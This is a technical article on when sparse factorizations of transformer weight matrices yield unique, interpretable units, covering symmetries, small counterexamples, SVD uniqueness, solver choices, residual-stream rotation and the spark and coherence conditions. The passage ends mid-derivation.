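# When the sparse units recovered from a network's weights are unique

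## Sparse factors, the units they define, and what uniqueness means

Most of the learned numbers in a neural network are entries in weight matrices. A layer multiplies its input activations, a list of numbers h, by a weight matrix W to produce the output hW. Row p of W holds the weights from input coordinate p to each output coordinate. In a trained transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, nearly all of these weights are nonzero, so each input coordinate affects nearly every output coordinate and the matrix has no obvious parts. This makes it hard to explain a behaviour by finding a circuit, a small set of internal parts that produces the behaviour.

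Factoring a layer's weight matrix W divides the layer into units. Write W = AB, where A has one row per input coordinate and m columns, and B has m rows and one column per output coordinate. Call the i-th column of A aᵢ and the i-th row of B bᵢ. Given an input h, the layer computes m numbers, zᵢ = haᵢ, then adds up the vectors zᵢbᵢ to get the output. Each i is a unit with a read vector aᵢ, a single value zᵢ, and a write vector bᵢ. Since W = a₁b₁ + … + aₘbₘ and each term aᵢbᵢ is a matrix of rank one, a unit is also called a rank-one path. If aᵢ and bᵢ are sparse (mostly zeros), the unit connects a few inputs to a few outputs, and an analyst can switch it off without changing the other terms of the sum. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds circuits for language models from such units, with a limit on the total number of nonzero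 entries in A and B.

A claim that "unit 205 does X" presupposes that unit 205 exists. If another factorization of the same matrix is just as exact and sparse but contains no such unit, the claim is partly about the analyst's choice of factorization. A similar problem can arise with circuits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) enumerated the candidate circuits in very small networks and found many that reproduced the same behaviour perfectly.

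### Mixing the units

Without sparsity the units are arbitrary. Take any invertible m-by-m matrix M and replace A by AM and B by M⁻¹B. The product does not change:

(AM)(M⁻¹B) = A(MM⁻¹)B = AB = W.

The units do change, because each new read vector is a weighted sum of the old ones, with weights from a column of M, and the activations change from z to zM. M has m² entries to choose, and every invertible choice gives the same W. When m equals the rank of W, this mixing is the only freedom, because the rows of B must form a basis of the row space of W, and an invertible matrix connects any two bases. When m is larger than the rank, the columns of A or the rows of B are linearly dependent, so one factor can also change by itself without changing the product.

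As a control, Yan and colleagues factored one output-projection matrix W of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, in two ways. The first was the singular value decomposition, a standard factorization into mutually perpendicular directions. For the second, they used a random orthogonal matrix as B and computed the matching A. Both products equal W exactly, but in the second factorization every unit writes along a random direction.

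Sparsity is meant to stop this. A typical M blends all the read vectors together, so each column of AM is nonzero wherever any of them was, and the zeros fill in. Requiring A and B to stay sparse therefore excludes almost every M. It can never exclude two kinds of change:

- Reordering. Unit 1 can become unit 7, provided its read vector and write vector move together.
- Rescaling. Multiplying aᵢ by any nonzero number λ and dividing bᵢ by λ leaves aᵢbᵢ as it was, and no zero appears or disappears. A negative λ flips both signs.

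Together these correspond to the matrices M with exactly one nonzero entry in each row and each column. Fixing every write vector at length one removes all of the rescaling except the sign, so Mu (2026), in *Sparsity Induced Identifiability in Matrix Tri-Factorisation*, states recovery results up to sign and order. Without that constraint, λ can make zᵢ arbitrarily large, so the size of zᵢ means nothing on its own. The contribution zᵢbᵢ does not depend on λ.

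Multiplying aᵢ by a nonzero λ and bᵢ by 1/λ leaves the rank-one matrix aᵢbᵢ unchanged. Zheng, Riccietti and Gribonval (2021), in *Identifiability in Two-Layer Sparse Matrix Factorization*, use the fact that a nonzero rank-one matrix determines its two vectors up to this rescaling. We can therefore test whether two factorizations have the same units by checking whether their collections of matrices aᵢbᵢ match, in any order.

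The hard part is determining whether sparsity rules out every other M. It does in the easy case where each row of A has a single nonzero entry and every unit is used by at least one row. Each row of AM is then a multiple of one row of M. An invertible M has no zero rows, so AM has at least as many nonzero entries as A, and it has exactly as many only if every row of M has a single nonzero entry, which makes M a reordering and rescaling. *Sparsity regularization via tree-structured environments for disentangled representations* (2024) proves a result of this form in a different setting, where each observed change affects one hidden factor. Assuming a single nonzero entry in each row of A is far too strong for a weight matrix, since it would make every row of W a multiple of some write vector. Statisticians met the same general problem long ago in factor analysis, which explains many measured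 variables by a few hidden ones. According to *Matching Criterion for Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis* (2025), the most prominent sufficient condition for the sparse version of that problem still dates from 1956.

### Rows as samples, write vectors as atoms

Most of the available theory comes from sparse coding, a branch of signal processing that represents each data sample as a combination of a few building blocks. The building blocks are atoms, the full set of them is a dictionary, and the short list of coefficients for one sample is its code. The translation to weight matrices takes one line. Row p of W is

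Aₚ₁b₁ + Aₚ₂b₂ + … + Aₚₘbₘ,

so each row of W is a sample, each write vector is an atom, and row p of A is the code of sample p. Mu sets up the two-factor model in the same orientation. A code is k-sparse if it has at most k nonzero entries, which here means that input coordinate p feeds at most k units.

Three differences matter when applying theorems from classical sparse coding. First, the codes are the rows of A, while the read vectors are its columns. A limit on the total number of nonzero entries in A keeps both sparse on average but doesn't limit any single row or column, so one input coordinate may feed hundreds of units even when A is very sparse. Second, classical sparse coding has dense atoms, whereas the write vectors here are also sparse, and the classical theorems don't use this extra information. Third, transposing the factorization swaps the roles: the columns of W become the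 samples, the read vectors become the atoms, and the columns of B become the codes. *CoSpaDi* (Makhov, Shopkhoev and colleagues, 2025), which compresses language models with a dense dictionary and sparse codes, works in this transposed form. A factorization with two sparse factors can be read either way, and a theorem may apply in one reading but not the other.

The number of samples matters more than any of these. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove that sufficiently many varied k-sparse samples determine both the atoms and the codes, up to order and scale, under a condition on the dictionary. The sample counts in their results grow with the number of ways to choose k atoms from m. A researcher coding natural images can get more samples by cutting patches from more photographs. For a weight matrix, the samples are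 its rows, and their number is fixed at one per layer input, which gives 3,072 for an output projection in the MLP blocks of GPT-2 Small. Running more text through the network yields more activations h, but no more rows of W. Makhov and colleagues place several layers' matrices side by side and fit a single dictionary to all of them, mainly to save storage. This gives more samples per dictionary but assumes that the layers share their atoms.

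A fixed number of samples also limits how many units one can sensibly look for. If m equals the number of rows, then A can be the identity matrix I and B can be W itself. Every code is then 1-sparse and the fit is perfect, but the "units" are just the input coordinates. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) puts an upper bound on the dictionary size partly to exclude this trivial solution. Weight factorizations can allow it. *Two Sparse Matrices are Better than One* (Boža and Macko, 2024) usually takes A to be square, so W = I·W has the permitted shape. The limit on nonzero entries excludes this factorization when W is dense, because B would be dense too, but it is a serious candidate when W is already sparse, because it adds only the nonzero entries of the identity.

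### The smallest failure

Sparsity does not always determine a unique factorization, even for a layer with two inputs, two outputs and two units. Let W be the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The layer maps an input (h₁, h₂) to (h₁, h₁ + h₂). W can be factored as W·I or as I·W, and each factorization has five nonzero entries, three in W and two in I.

| Factorization | Unit | Activation | Writes to | Rank-one matrix |
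|---|---|---|---|---|
| W·I | 1 | h₁ | output 1 | [[1, 0], [0, 0]] |
| W·I | 2 | h₁ + h₂ | output 2 | [[0, 1], [0, 1]] |
| I·W | 1 | h₁ | outputs 1 and 2 | [[1, 1], [0, 0]] |
| I·W | 2 | h₂ | output 2 | [[0, 0], [0, 1]] |

Both pairs of rank-one matrices add up to W, but they have no matrix in common, so no reordering or rescaling turns the units of W·I into those of I·W. The mixing matrix that does is M = W⁻¹ = [[1, −1], [0, 1]], which has three nonzero entries. In W·I one unit adds the inputs together before writing, whereas in I·W the addition happens at the output. Which units feed output 2 therefore depends on the factorization.

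Five is also the fewest nonzero entries A and B can have in total. W has rank two, so A and B must both be invertible, and each needs at least two nonzero entries. If both had exactly two, each would only reorder and rescale, and their product would have two nonzero entries, but W has three. With a total of five, the factor with two nonzero entries only reorders and rescales, so the other is W up to order and scale. Up to those same changes, W·I and I·W are therefore the only sparsest exact factorizations, and minimizing the number of nonzero entries does not determine which one to use.

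Allowing a sixth nonzero entry makes things much worse. For every number t,

W = [[1, 1 + t], [0, 1]] · [[1, −t], [0, 1]].

At t = 0 this is W·I and at t = −1 it is I·W. Every other t gives an exact factorization with six nonzero entries, and no two values of t give the same units. The same change can be made inside a large factorization. For two units i and j, adding t times aᵢ to aⱼ and subtracting t times bⱼ from bᵢ leaves the product unchanged. If the support of aᵢ (the set of positions where it is nonzero) lies inside the support of aⱼ, and the support of bⱼ lies inside that of bᵢ, this creates no new nonzero entries. One such pair of units therefore gives a continuum of equally sparse factorizations.

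### Essential uniqueness

Order and scale are always free, so a useful definition of uniqueness ignores them. The definition takes a fixed number of units m and a set of allowed pairs (A, B), such as all pairs with at most K nonzero entries in total. An allowed pair is essentially unique, or identifiable, if every other allowed pair with the same product has the same units up to reordering and rescaling. Zheng and colleagues and *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024) both give definitions of this form.

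The allowed set K is part of the definition of uniqueness. A pair that is essentially unique in K remains so in any smaller set that contains it, but may not in a larger one. Surplus units can also destroy uniqueness. Zheng and colleagues show that a unit with a zero read vector and a nonzero write vector rules out uniqueness, because deleting the write vector leaves the product unchanged. If a unit is idle and the limit on nonzero entries allows more of them, one can also split a working unit in two without changing the product, by giving both halves the same read vector and dividing the write vector between them.

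A narrow enough set of allowed factors, on the other hand, makes almost any factorization unique. For the earlier example W = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], if we require every row of A to be 1-sparse, the factorization I·W is essentially unique. If we instead require every column of B to be 1-sparse, W·I is essentially unique. These factorizations give different units for the same matrix, so the constraint determines which units we recover.

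Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of identifiability in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*. Statistical identifiability means that fitting a model always leads to the same representation, up to some group of simple transformations. Structural identifiability means that the representation also matches the hidden factors that produced the data. Sparse coding theorems usually concern whether one can recover the sparse A and B that generated the samples. As far as anyone knows, training did not generate W by multiplying two sparse matrices, so for a trained matrix, essential uniqueness supports the more modest conclusion that W has only one description of the permitted kind.

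Zheng and colleagues distinguish instance uniqueness, which concerns one matrix, from uniform uniqueness, which requires every allowed pair of factors to be essentially unique. Suppose we allow two units and at most five nonzero entries. The 2-by-2 identity matrix then has an essentially unique factorization, by the same counting argument as above, but [[1, 1], [0, 1]] has two different ones, so uniform uniqueness fails for the class. Someone judging a particular factorization needs instance uniqueness. Uniform uniqueness would be sufficient, but its failure proves little about that particular matrix.

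Some results hold for almost every member of a class. Garfinkle and Hillar show that if one draws the dictionary and the nonzero code entries from continuous probability distributions, with enough samples on suitable supports, the data have a stable sparse representation with probability one. This may not carry over to a trained matrix, which is not a random draw, because training could well make the exceptional cases more likely.

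### Three questions about one matrix

Even when the matrix and the allowed set are both fixed, uniqueness can mean that there is only one best solution, that all nearly-best solutions are alike, or that the solver returns the same solution each time. Some of these can be true while others are false.

Essential uniqueness concerns the best solution when an exact factorization exists. In practice the sparse product usually only approximates W, and the best solution is the one with the smallest error within the limit. That solution is unique only if a single allowed product is closest to W and that product has only one allowed factorization. Theorems about exact factorization apply to the second condition but not the first.

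Nearly-best solutions can differ even when the best one is unique. Suppose that in the 2-by-2 example the penalty for a nonzero entry is slightly higher in A than in B. Then I·W is the unique best factorization, because its A has two nonzero entries and the A of W·I has three. But W·I is also exact, its total penalty is only slightly higher, and its units are as different from those of I·W as before. Garfinkle and Hillar define the desired property, stability, for sparse codes. For any required accuracy, there must be an error level below which every k-sparse solution has atoms and codes within that accuracy of the original ones, after reordering and rescaling.

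*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies models that score each possible output by the inner product of two learned vectors, a family that includes language models and ordinary classifiers. Under a mild condition, if two such models have exactly equal output probabilities, their internal representations differ only by an invertible linear map. But the paper also constructs pairs of models whose output probabilities are arbitrarily close and whose representations are not related by any linear map. The result concerns activations, not factors of a weight matrix, so it does not transfer directly, but it shows that we cannot assume an exact uniqueness theorem still holds when there is a small error.

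Whether a solver returns the same factors on every run is a separate question from whether the best factors are unique. Boža and Macko note that finding the best pair of sparse factors is NP-hard even when the positions of the zeros are known, so they use a heuristic that improves A and B in turn. Makhov and colleagues also don't claim to reach the global optimum. Such a solver can stop in different places on different runs even if the best solution is unique and stable. Nelson and colleagues' definition does not cover this, since it compares only solutions that reach the minimum. A solver can also return the same factors on every run when the best solution is not unique. For W = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], a solver that always starts from A = I and then improves B and A in turn will find the exact answer I·W at its first step and stay there, so no run will find W·I, which is also exact.

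## Factoring a trained weight matrix and the choices that shape the units

Sparse Weight Decomposition (SWD) fits two sparse factors to a trained weight matrix without training a new network. Yan and colleagues used it to obtain unit 205 from layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, then used the unit's read vector to edit how the model completes "The opposite of up is". Boža and Macko built SWD's solver, Double Sparse Factorization (DSF), to compress models. Several settings that now shape the units were therefore chosen to keep models small and accurate, without regard to the units themselves.

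### The objective and the solver

The factors should reproduce the layer's outputs on the inputs that the layer actually receives. Yan and colleagues run some calibration text through the network, record the layer's input activations h, and look for the A and B that minimize the average of

‖hW − hAB‖²,

with at most K nonzero entries in A and B together. Let E = W − AB be the error in the weights, and let G be the average of hᵀh, a matrix whose entries are the average products of pairs of input coordinates. The objective is then the trace of EᵀGE. If G were diagonal, this would be a sum over the rows of E, with row p weighted by the average square of input p, so a row of W would count for more when its input is usually large. The off-diagonal entries of G let errors in two rows cancel when their inputs tend to occur together. Replacing G by the identity gives a variant that needs no data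 and minimizes ‖W − AB‖², the summed squared error over all the weights.

The budget K is (1 − s) times the number of nonzero entries in W, where s is the sparsity. At 50% sparsity, A and B together have half as many nonzero entries as W.

DSF first divides K into separate budgets for A and B, then improves each factor in turn while holding the other fixed. Each improvement is a regression with a limit on the number of nonzero coefficients, which DSF solves approximately with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). Each ADMM iteration starts with a least-squares fit that penalizes moving away from the current sparse solution and produces a dense candidate. Hard thresholding then keeps the largest entries, up to the budget, and sets the rest to zero. A third matrix accumulates the difference between the dense and sparse versions and corrects the next fit. In SWD, each improvement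 takes five iterations, and only the first two can change which entries are nonzero. SWD goes through both factors 40 times for GPT-2 and eight times for Alibaba's Qwen models.

Boža and Macko found that this procedure often got stuck in local optima, solutions that small changes cannot improve. They therefore weaken the penalty at the start of each improvement, strongly in early rounds and less in later ones, so the factors can move away from the previous solution.

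When the alternation ends, SWD freezes both supports and all of A, and refits the remaining entries of B to the calibration activations. In Boža and Macko's tests on LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta, this refit lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, only from 5.61 to 5.58 when the factors kept half of the original number of weights, but from 10.82 to 8.01 when they kept 30%. For language models, DSF chooses the supports by factoring a version of W in which each row is multiplied by the typical size of its input, and SWD rescales W in the same way. The calibration text therefore affects the pattern of zeros through one number per input coordinate, and correlations between inputs affect only the refit.

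One of Boža and Macko's experiments bears directly on uniqueness. They drew the support of one factor at random, used the same random support throughout the network, and let the solver choose the rest. With half of the original number of weights, perplexity on LLaMA-2-7B was 6.05, compared with 5.58 for the normal method and 5.12 for the original model. The random support roughly doubled the increase in perplexity, but the result was still better than the 6.33 of the best method they tried that prunes W to a single sparse matrix. So the product can still be a fairly good approximation when one side of every unit has arbitrary wiring. With 30% of the weights, the random support did much worse, at 16.49 against 8.01 for the normal method, so there is less freedom to choose the wiring arbitrarily when fewer weights are kept.

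### Connections per unit

SWD normally sets m to the smaller dimension of W. The main GPT-2 experiment uses the output projection of the layer 8 MLP, which maps 3,072 neurons to 768 output coordinates, so m is 768, A is 3,072 by 768, and B is 768 by 768. For a rectangular W, the square factor has a fixed density of 25%, and the other factor gets the rest of K. Yan and colleagues do not state how many connections a unit has, but the averages can be calculated from these settings.

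| Sparsity | Nonzero entries in A and B | Inputs read per unit | Outputs written per unit | Connections per unit (of 3,840) | Units reading each input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,179,648 | 1,344 | 192 | 1,536 | 336 |
| 75% | 589,824 | 576 | 192 | 768 | 144 |
| 87.5% | 294,912 | 192 | 192 | 384 | 48 |

These units are not very sparse. At 50% sparsity, an average unit reads from 44% of the neurons and writes to a quarter of the output coordinates. In sparse coding terms, the average code uses 336 of the 768 atoms. Raising the sparsity to 75% makes only the read vectors sparser, because the density of B stays the same.

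The model card for the released factors, *Sparse Weight Decomposition Checkpoints*, defines s differently, as the share of zeros among all entries of A and B. Together, A and B have 25% more entries than W, so that definition would give 1,920 connections per unit at s = 50% and 960 at s = 75%. The table uses the paper's definition. Anyone working with the released files should count the nonzero entries directly.

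Units also vary around these averages, since the budget applies to a whole factor and not to each unit. The 12 output projections of GPT-2 Small have 12 × 768 = 9,216 units in total, but Yan and colleagues count only 9,208 with at least one read and one write connection. The other eight are idle, and idle units can rule out uniqueness.

### How well the factors work

The first test measures how the model's predictions change when AB replaces W and everything else stays the same. Each row of the table gives the change in cross-entropy loss, the average penalty for mispredicting the next token, for a single MLP output matrix.

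| Model | Change at 50% | Calibration tokens | Change at 75% | Calibration tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.0009 | 16,384 | 0.0083 | 16,384 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.0012 | 1,024 | 0.0050 | 1.05 million |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.0007 | 1,024 | 0.0012 | 1.05 million |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0007 | 2,048 | 0.0006 | 1.05 million |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.0004 | 2,048 | −0.0004 | 1.05 million |

These changes in loss are all small, but AB can still be far from W. For GPT-2 at 75% sparsity, the error ‖W − AB‖ is 41.5% of ‖W‖, which matters for any theorem that assumes W = AB exactly. The variant that doesn't use data has a lower error, 36.6%, but harms predictions more at high sparsity because it uses part of its capacity to fit input directions that rarely occur.

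To build a circuit, Yan and colleagues score each unit by its estimated contribution to the gap between right and wrong answers on a task, then select the k highest-scoring units. They test sufficiency by replacing the activations of all the other units with their averages and measuring how much of the gap remains. They test necessity by replacing the selected units' activations instead and measuring how far the gap falls. They measure a circuit's size as either k or its number of active edges, which are the nonzero read and write weights of the selected units.

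The main comparison is with transcoders, small networks trained to reproduce a layer's output through hidden features, only a few of which are active at a time. At nearly equal loss, SWD reached the same sufficiency and necessity with fewer active edges than the transcoders on all four GPT-2 tasks, which were comparing years, identifying the indirect object of a sentence, completing docstrings and choosing gendered pronouns. SWD used 16,384 tokens of calibration text, while the transcoders used about two million tokens of training text.

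The largest gap that Yan and colleagues report is on the year comparison, where SWD at 75% sparsity needed 12,303 active edges and a transcoder needed 184,320. The two are not matched for loss, which is 0.0083 for the SWD replacement and 0.0005 for the transcoder. A transcoder feature connects to all 3,840 inputs and outputs, so 184,320 edges make exactly 48 features, while 12,303 edges is about what 16 average SWD units have. On those figures, the fifteenfold saving comes from using a third as many units, each with a fifth of the connections. The lower number of connections per unit is built into the method and would hold for any 16 units, however well they fit the task.

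Results were more mixed when both methods replaced the entire MLP, as transcoders normally do. SWD often needed fewer edges to reach the same necessity, but the transcoder was competitive in several comparisons of sufficiency and unit count.

Replacing many matrices at once is harder because the errors accumulate. When Yan and colleagues factored all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small at about 68% sparsity, the loss was 3.90. They then fine-tuned the nonzero entries on next-token prediction, keeping their positions fixed, and the loss fell to 3.44. A model of the same size and sparsity that they trained from scratch reached 3.45, using 2.88 billion tokens compared with about 21 million for SWD. Fine-tuning changes the units' weights and no longer fits AB to W, so the resulting units belong to a new model that behaves much like GPT-2 and are not strictly a factorization of GPT-2's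 own weights.

Some of the units are easy to interpret. Yan and colleagues had a language model describe the passages that most strongly activated each of six high-scoring units from the year-comparison circuit, and four of the descriptions concerned numbers, quantities or measurements. The edit with unit 205 made "down" more likely relative to "left" and disturbed unrelated prompts less than an edit with a randomly chosen unit did. But an edit built directly from the activation on that prompt worked even better, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the unit is one of the network's own parts.

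### The dense controls and the uniqueness of the SVD

Some of SWD's advantage could come from dividing W into units, whether or not they are sparse. Yan and colleagues tested this with two exact, dense factorizations, the singular value decomposition (SVD) and one with a random orthogonal B, which they repeated with ten seeds. Both needed more active edges than SWD to reach the same sufficiency or necessity. But their units have all 3,840 connections, so counting edges again gives SWD an advantage of 2.5 or 5 times from the start. The number of selected units is a fairer measure, and it gave closer results. SWD needed fewer units in most comparisons, but the dense controls were competitive on indirect objects and at low levels of necessity on docstrings.

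The two controls differ in another way. The SVD usually has only one solution, while the random construction has infinitely many. To see why, write W as a sum of terms σᵢuᵢvᵢ, where the columns uᵢ have length one and are perpendicular to each other, the rows vᵢ are too, and the singular values σᵢ are positive. Let the read vectors be σᵢuᵢ and the write vectors vᵢ. This pair satisfies two conditions:

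- BBᵀ = I, because the write vectors are perpendicular and have length one.
- AᵀA is a diagonal matrix D with entries σᵢ², because the read vectors are perpendicular.

Now suppose that AM and M⁻¹B also satisfy both conditions. The first requires M⁻¹(M⁻¹)ᵀ = I, so M must be orthogonal. The second requires MᵀDM to be diagonal, so each column of M must be an eigenvector of D. If the singular values are all different, the only eigenvectors of D are multiples of the coordinate directions, so M can only reorder the units and flip their signs. Ribot (2026), in *Unifying singular value decompositions of tensors via aligned orthogonality*, likewise states that the decomposition is unique if the nonzero singular values are distinct. When two singular values are equal, every direction in the plane spanned by their coordinate directions is an eigenvector, so the two units can rotate within that plane.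 *σ-PCA* (2023) describes this ambiguity.

The random control meets the first condition but not the second, so any orthogonal B gives an exact factorization. This argument doesn't depend on sparsity. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) has two different sparsest factorizations, but its SVD is unique because its singular values, 1.618 and 0.618, differ. Neither factor in that SVD contains a zero.

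This uniqueness doesn't make the SVD units more faithful to the network. The analyst imposes the requirement that read and write vectors be perpendicular, just like a limit on nonzero entries, and there is no obvious reason why training would produce units that meet it. Weighting the inputs by their calibration statistics before taking the SVD would give a different set of units, which would usually also be unique.

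### Settings that change the units

With SWD, the analyst has several choices to make before any fitting starts.

Yan and colleagues usually set m, the number of units, to the smaller dimension of W, but in one analysis they used 1,536 units for the input projection of the layer 8 MLP, whose smaller dimension is 768. With K fixed, doubling m halves the average number of connections per unit. Here it also makes m larger than the rank of W, so one factor can change while the other stays the same.

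Each sparsity level is a separate fit, so unit 205 at 50% sparsity need not resemble unit 205 at 75%. Boža and Macko chose by hand how to split the nonzero entries between the two factors, and found that putting about a third in one and two thirds in the other worked well. Under SWD's settings for the GPT-2 matrix, the write vectors get an eighth of the nonzero entries at 50% sparsity and a quarter at 75%. A different split would give units that read from fewer neurons and write more widely, or the reverse.

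Yan and colleagues fitted the factors behind the GPT-2 circuits to 16,384 calibration tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational web pages. Unit 205 comes from a separate fit to 131,072 tokens of Wikipedia articles from WikiText-2, so it may not belong to any of those circuits, even if one of them contains a unit with the same number.

SWD starts the square factor at the identity and the other factor at a pruned copy of the rescaled W. For the output projection, the square factor is B, so unit i begins by writing only to output coordinate i. For the input projection with 768 units, the square factor is A, so unit i begins by reading only input coordinate i. Boža and Macko also tried random starts and the SVD before settling on this start. A different start may well lead to different units, but repeated runs on the same data will not reveal this because the identity involves no random numbers.

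### The coordinates in which we count zeros

The last choice is which coordinates to measure sparsity in, since a vector can be sparse in one set of coordinates but not in another. This choice is easy to miss because it looks like a fact about the network. The network determines the coordinates more fully on one side of an MLP matrix than on the other.

The coordinates on the neuron side are fixed because GPT-2 applies a nonlinear function, GELU, to each neuron separately. Rotating the neurons before GELU and rotating them back afterwards would change the result, so the only change that preserves it is reordering them. *AERO* (2024) describes this as the nonlinearity breaking the rotational invariance of the hidden space. It is therefore meaningful to say that a unit of the output projection reads from 576 neurons.

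The other side is the residual stream, the vector of 768 numbers that every block of GPT-2 reads from and adds to. No function acts on its coordinates one at a time, apart from the normalization step. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove that rotating the stream by any orthogonal matrix Q leaves the model's output unchanged if the normalization only divides by the vector's length. The rotation replaces every matrix W that writes to the stream with WQ and puts the inverse of Q in front of every matrix that reads from it.

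GPT-2 needs some preparation first, because its normalization, LayerNorm, also subtracts the mean of the 768 coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues deal with this by subtracting the mean of each row of an output matrix from that row, which does not affect the predictions, and by moving LayerNorm's learned scales into the matrices that follow. So even without a rotation, the network's function does not fully determine W, because we can add a constant to every entry of a row and the next LayerNorm will remove it.

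Rotating W by Q gives WQ = A(BQ). The read vectors don't change, but each write vector bᵢ becomes bᵢQ, which usually has no zeros. At 75% sparsity, an average unit would go from 768 connections to 1,344 but still do the same thing. If we ran the solver on WQ, it would search for write vectors that are sparse in the new coordinates, and these would generally belong to different units.

Rotation can even decide whether the sparsest factorization is unique. Let W be the 2-by-2 identity, from two neurons to two residual coordinates. With two units, its sparsest exact factorization is I·I, with four nonzero entries, and this is essentially unique. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the matrix is

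Q = (1/√2) · [[1, 1], [−1, 1]],

and an exact factorization needs at least six nonzero entries. I·Q has six, and its units are the original ones in the new coordinates. Q·I also has six, but each of its units reads from both neurons. A third solution is [[1, 0], [−1, 1]] · (1/√2)[[1, 1], [0, 2]], which has yet another pair of units. The network computes the same function before and after the rotation, but sparsity determines the units only before it.

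The SVD does not have this problem. Rotating W to WQ only rotates each vᵢ, so the units are the same in every set of perpendicular coordinates. Ribot notes this for a wider class of decompositions.

One argument for keeping the original coordinates is that training makes them special, and there is some evidence that it does. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that a few residual coordinates take extreme values far more often than they would if the coordinates were arbitrary. They also rotated a model with a suitable normalization and saw almost no change in its loss, so the model does not need these coordinates to work. They mainly suspect that Adam, the usual training algorithm, is the cause, because it rescales the update of each weight separately. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains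 that if we rotate a network's parameters, train it and rotate back, plain gradient descent gives the same model as training without the rotation, but Adam does not.

The effect appears to be modest. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched individual coordinates across 12 language models, including four sizes of GPT-2. The average correlation between matched coordinates was 0.27, and a random rotation reduced it to 0.25. The drop occurred for every pair of models they compared, but the best rotation they could find gave a better match than the original coordinates. These results concern activations and don't show that write vectors should be sparse in the original coordinates.

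Other coordinates can be much better for sparsity. In *DenoiseRotator*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025) learned rotations that leave a model's function unchanged and concentrate the importance of its weights in fewer entries. They then set half of the weights to zero. On Qwen2.5-7B, whose original perplexity is 6.85, removing the smallest weights gave a perplexity of 198.88 without the rotations and 9.27 with them. With SparseGPT, a more careful pruning method, the rotations lowered perplexity from 8.46 to 7.60. *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) also searches for rotations that make weights easier to compress into structured matrices. Both methods replace W with a single compressed matrix or another structured form, so their figures do not apply to SWD, but they give good reason to try rotating the residual stream first when the goal is the sparsest possible units.

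Gu and colleagues rotate only the residual side of the MLP output matrix, because the neurons have to stay where they are. In attention, they also rotate the space between the value matrix and the output matrix. Neither side of the attention output matrix therefore has fully fixed coordinates, so the number of read connections for its units is as much a matter of choice as the number of write connections.

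## Checking one factor when the other is known: spark, coherence and sparsity

To prove that a factorization W = AB is essentially unique, one has to show that no other write vectors would work, and that no other codes would work with these write vectors. Zheng and colleagues prove that these two conditions together are equivalent to essential uniqueness when A and B are constrained separately and the constraints treat all units alike. The codes are easier to check, because W = AB is linear in A once B is fixed. Checking them can also quickly rule out a factorization, since the read vectors are not unique if a second A, as sparse as the first, gives the same W with the same B.

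With B fixed, we can solve for each row of A separately. Let w be one row of W and c the matching row of A, so that w = cB. This is a system of n equations, one per output coordinate, in m unknowns, one per unit. If m is larger than n, a solvable system has infinitely many solutions, and only the sparsity of c can single one out. Compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse vectors from few linear measurements, gives conditions under which sparsity is enough.

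### The spark condition

The spark of B is the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent. Every sample has at most one k-sparse code exactly when every set of 2k atoms is linearly independent, that is, when the spark is greater than 2k.

Suppose any 2k atoms are linearly independent and two k-sparse codes c and c′ give the same sample. Then (c − c′)B = 0. Since c − c′ has at most 2k nonzero entries, this is a linear relation among at most 2k atoms, so all its coefficients are zero and c = c′.

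If some 2k atoms are dependent, then dB = 0 for some nonzero vector d with at most 2k nonzero entries. We can write d as c − c′, where c contains at most k of those entries and c′ contains the rest, also at most k, with their signs reversed. Then cB − c′B = dB = 0, so c and c′ are two different k-sparse codes for the same sample.

The atoms b₁ = (1, 0), b₂ = (0, 1) and b₃ = (1, 1) have spark 3, because any two are linearly independent but the three together are dependent. Every 1-sparse code is therefore unique. But the sample (2, 1) has three 2-sparse codes: 2b₁ + b₂, b₁ + b₃ and 2b₃ − b₂.

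The same argument works for a single row. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) shows that if two different codes represent the same sample, their numbers of nonzero entries add up to at least the spark. A code whose number of nonzero entries is less than half the spark is therefore the sparsest possible, and we can confirm this without searching through the alternatives.

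SWD's budget covers A as a whole. Zheng and colleagues show that under a total budget of s, every possible A is unique only if every set of 2s atoms is independent, since a single row could use up the whole budget. SWD's budgets run to hundreds of thousands, so in practice all m atoms would have to be independent. Limiting the number of inputs to each unit has the same drawback, because one input could still feed every unit.

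A particular A can still be unique when this fails. Suppose that A uses its whole budget of nonzero entries and that each of its rows has fewer nonzero entries than half the spark. Any other code for a row then has more nonzero entries than the present one, so changing any row increases the total and exceeds the budget. The condition therefore depends on the largest number of nonzero entries in any row of A, not the average.

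### Mutual coherence

The spark is hard to compute. A direct check of the condition for k = 16 would have to go through every set of 32 atoms chosen from 3,072, and there are about 10⁷⁶ of them. Mutual coherence, written μ, is the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms. It is much easier to compute because 3,072 atoms have only 4.7 million pairs.

Coherence gives a lower bound on the spark. Scale every atom to length one, and suppose that dB = 0, where d has p nonzero entries. Let dⱼ be the largest of them in absolute value. Taking the inner product of dB with bⱼ gives

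0 = dⱼ + (the sum over i ≠ j of dᵢ times the cosine between bᵢ and bⱼ).

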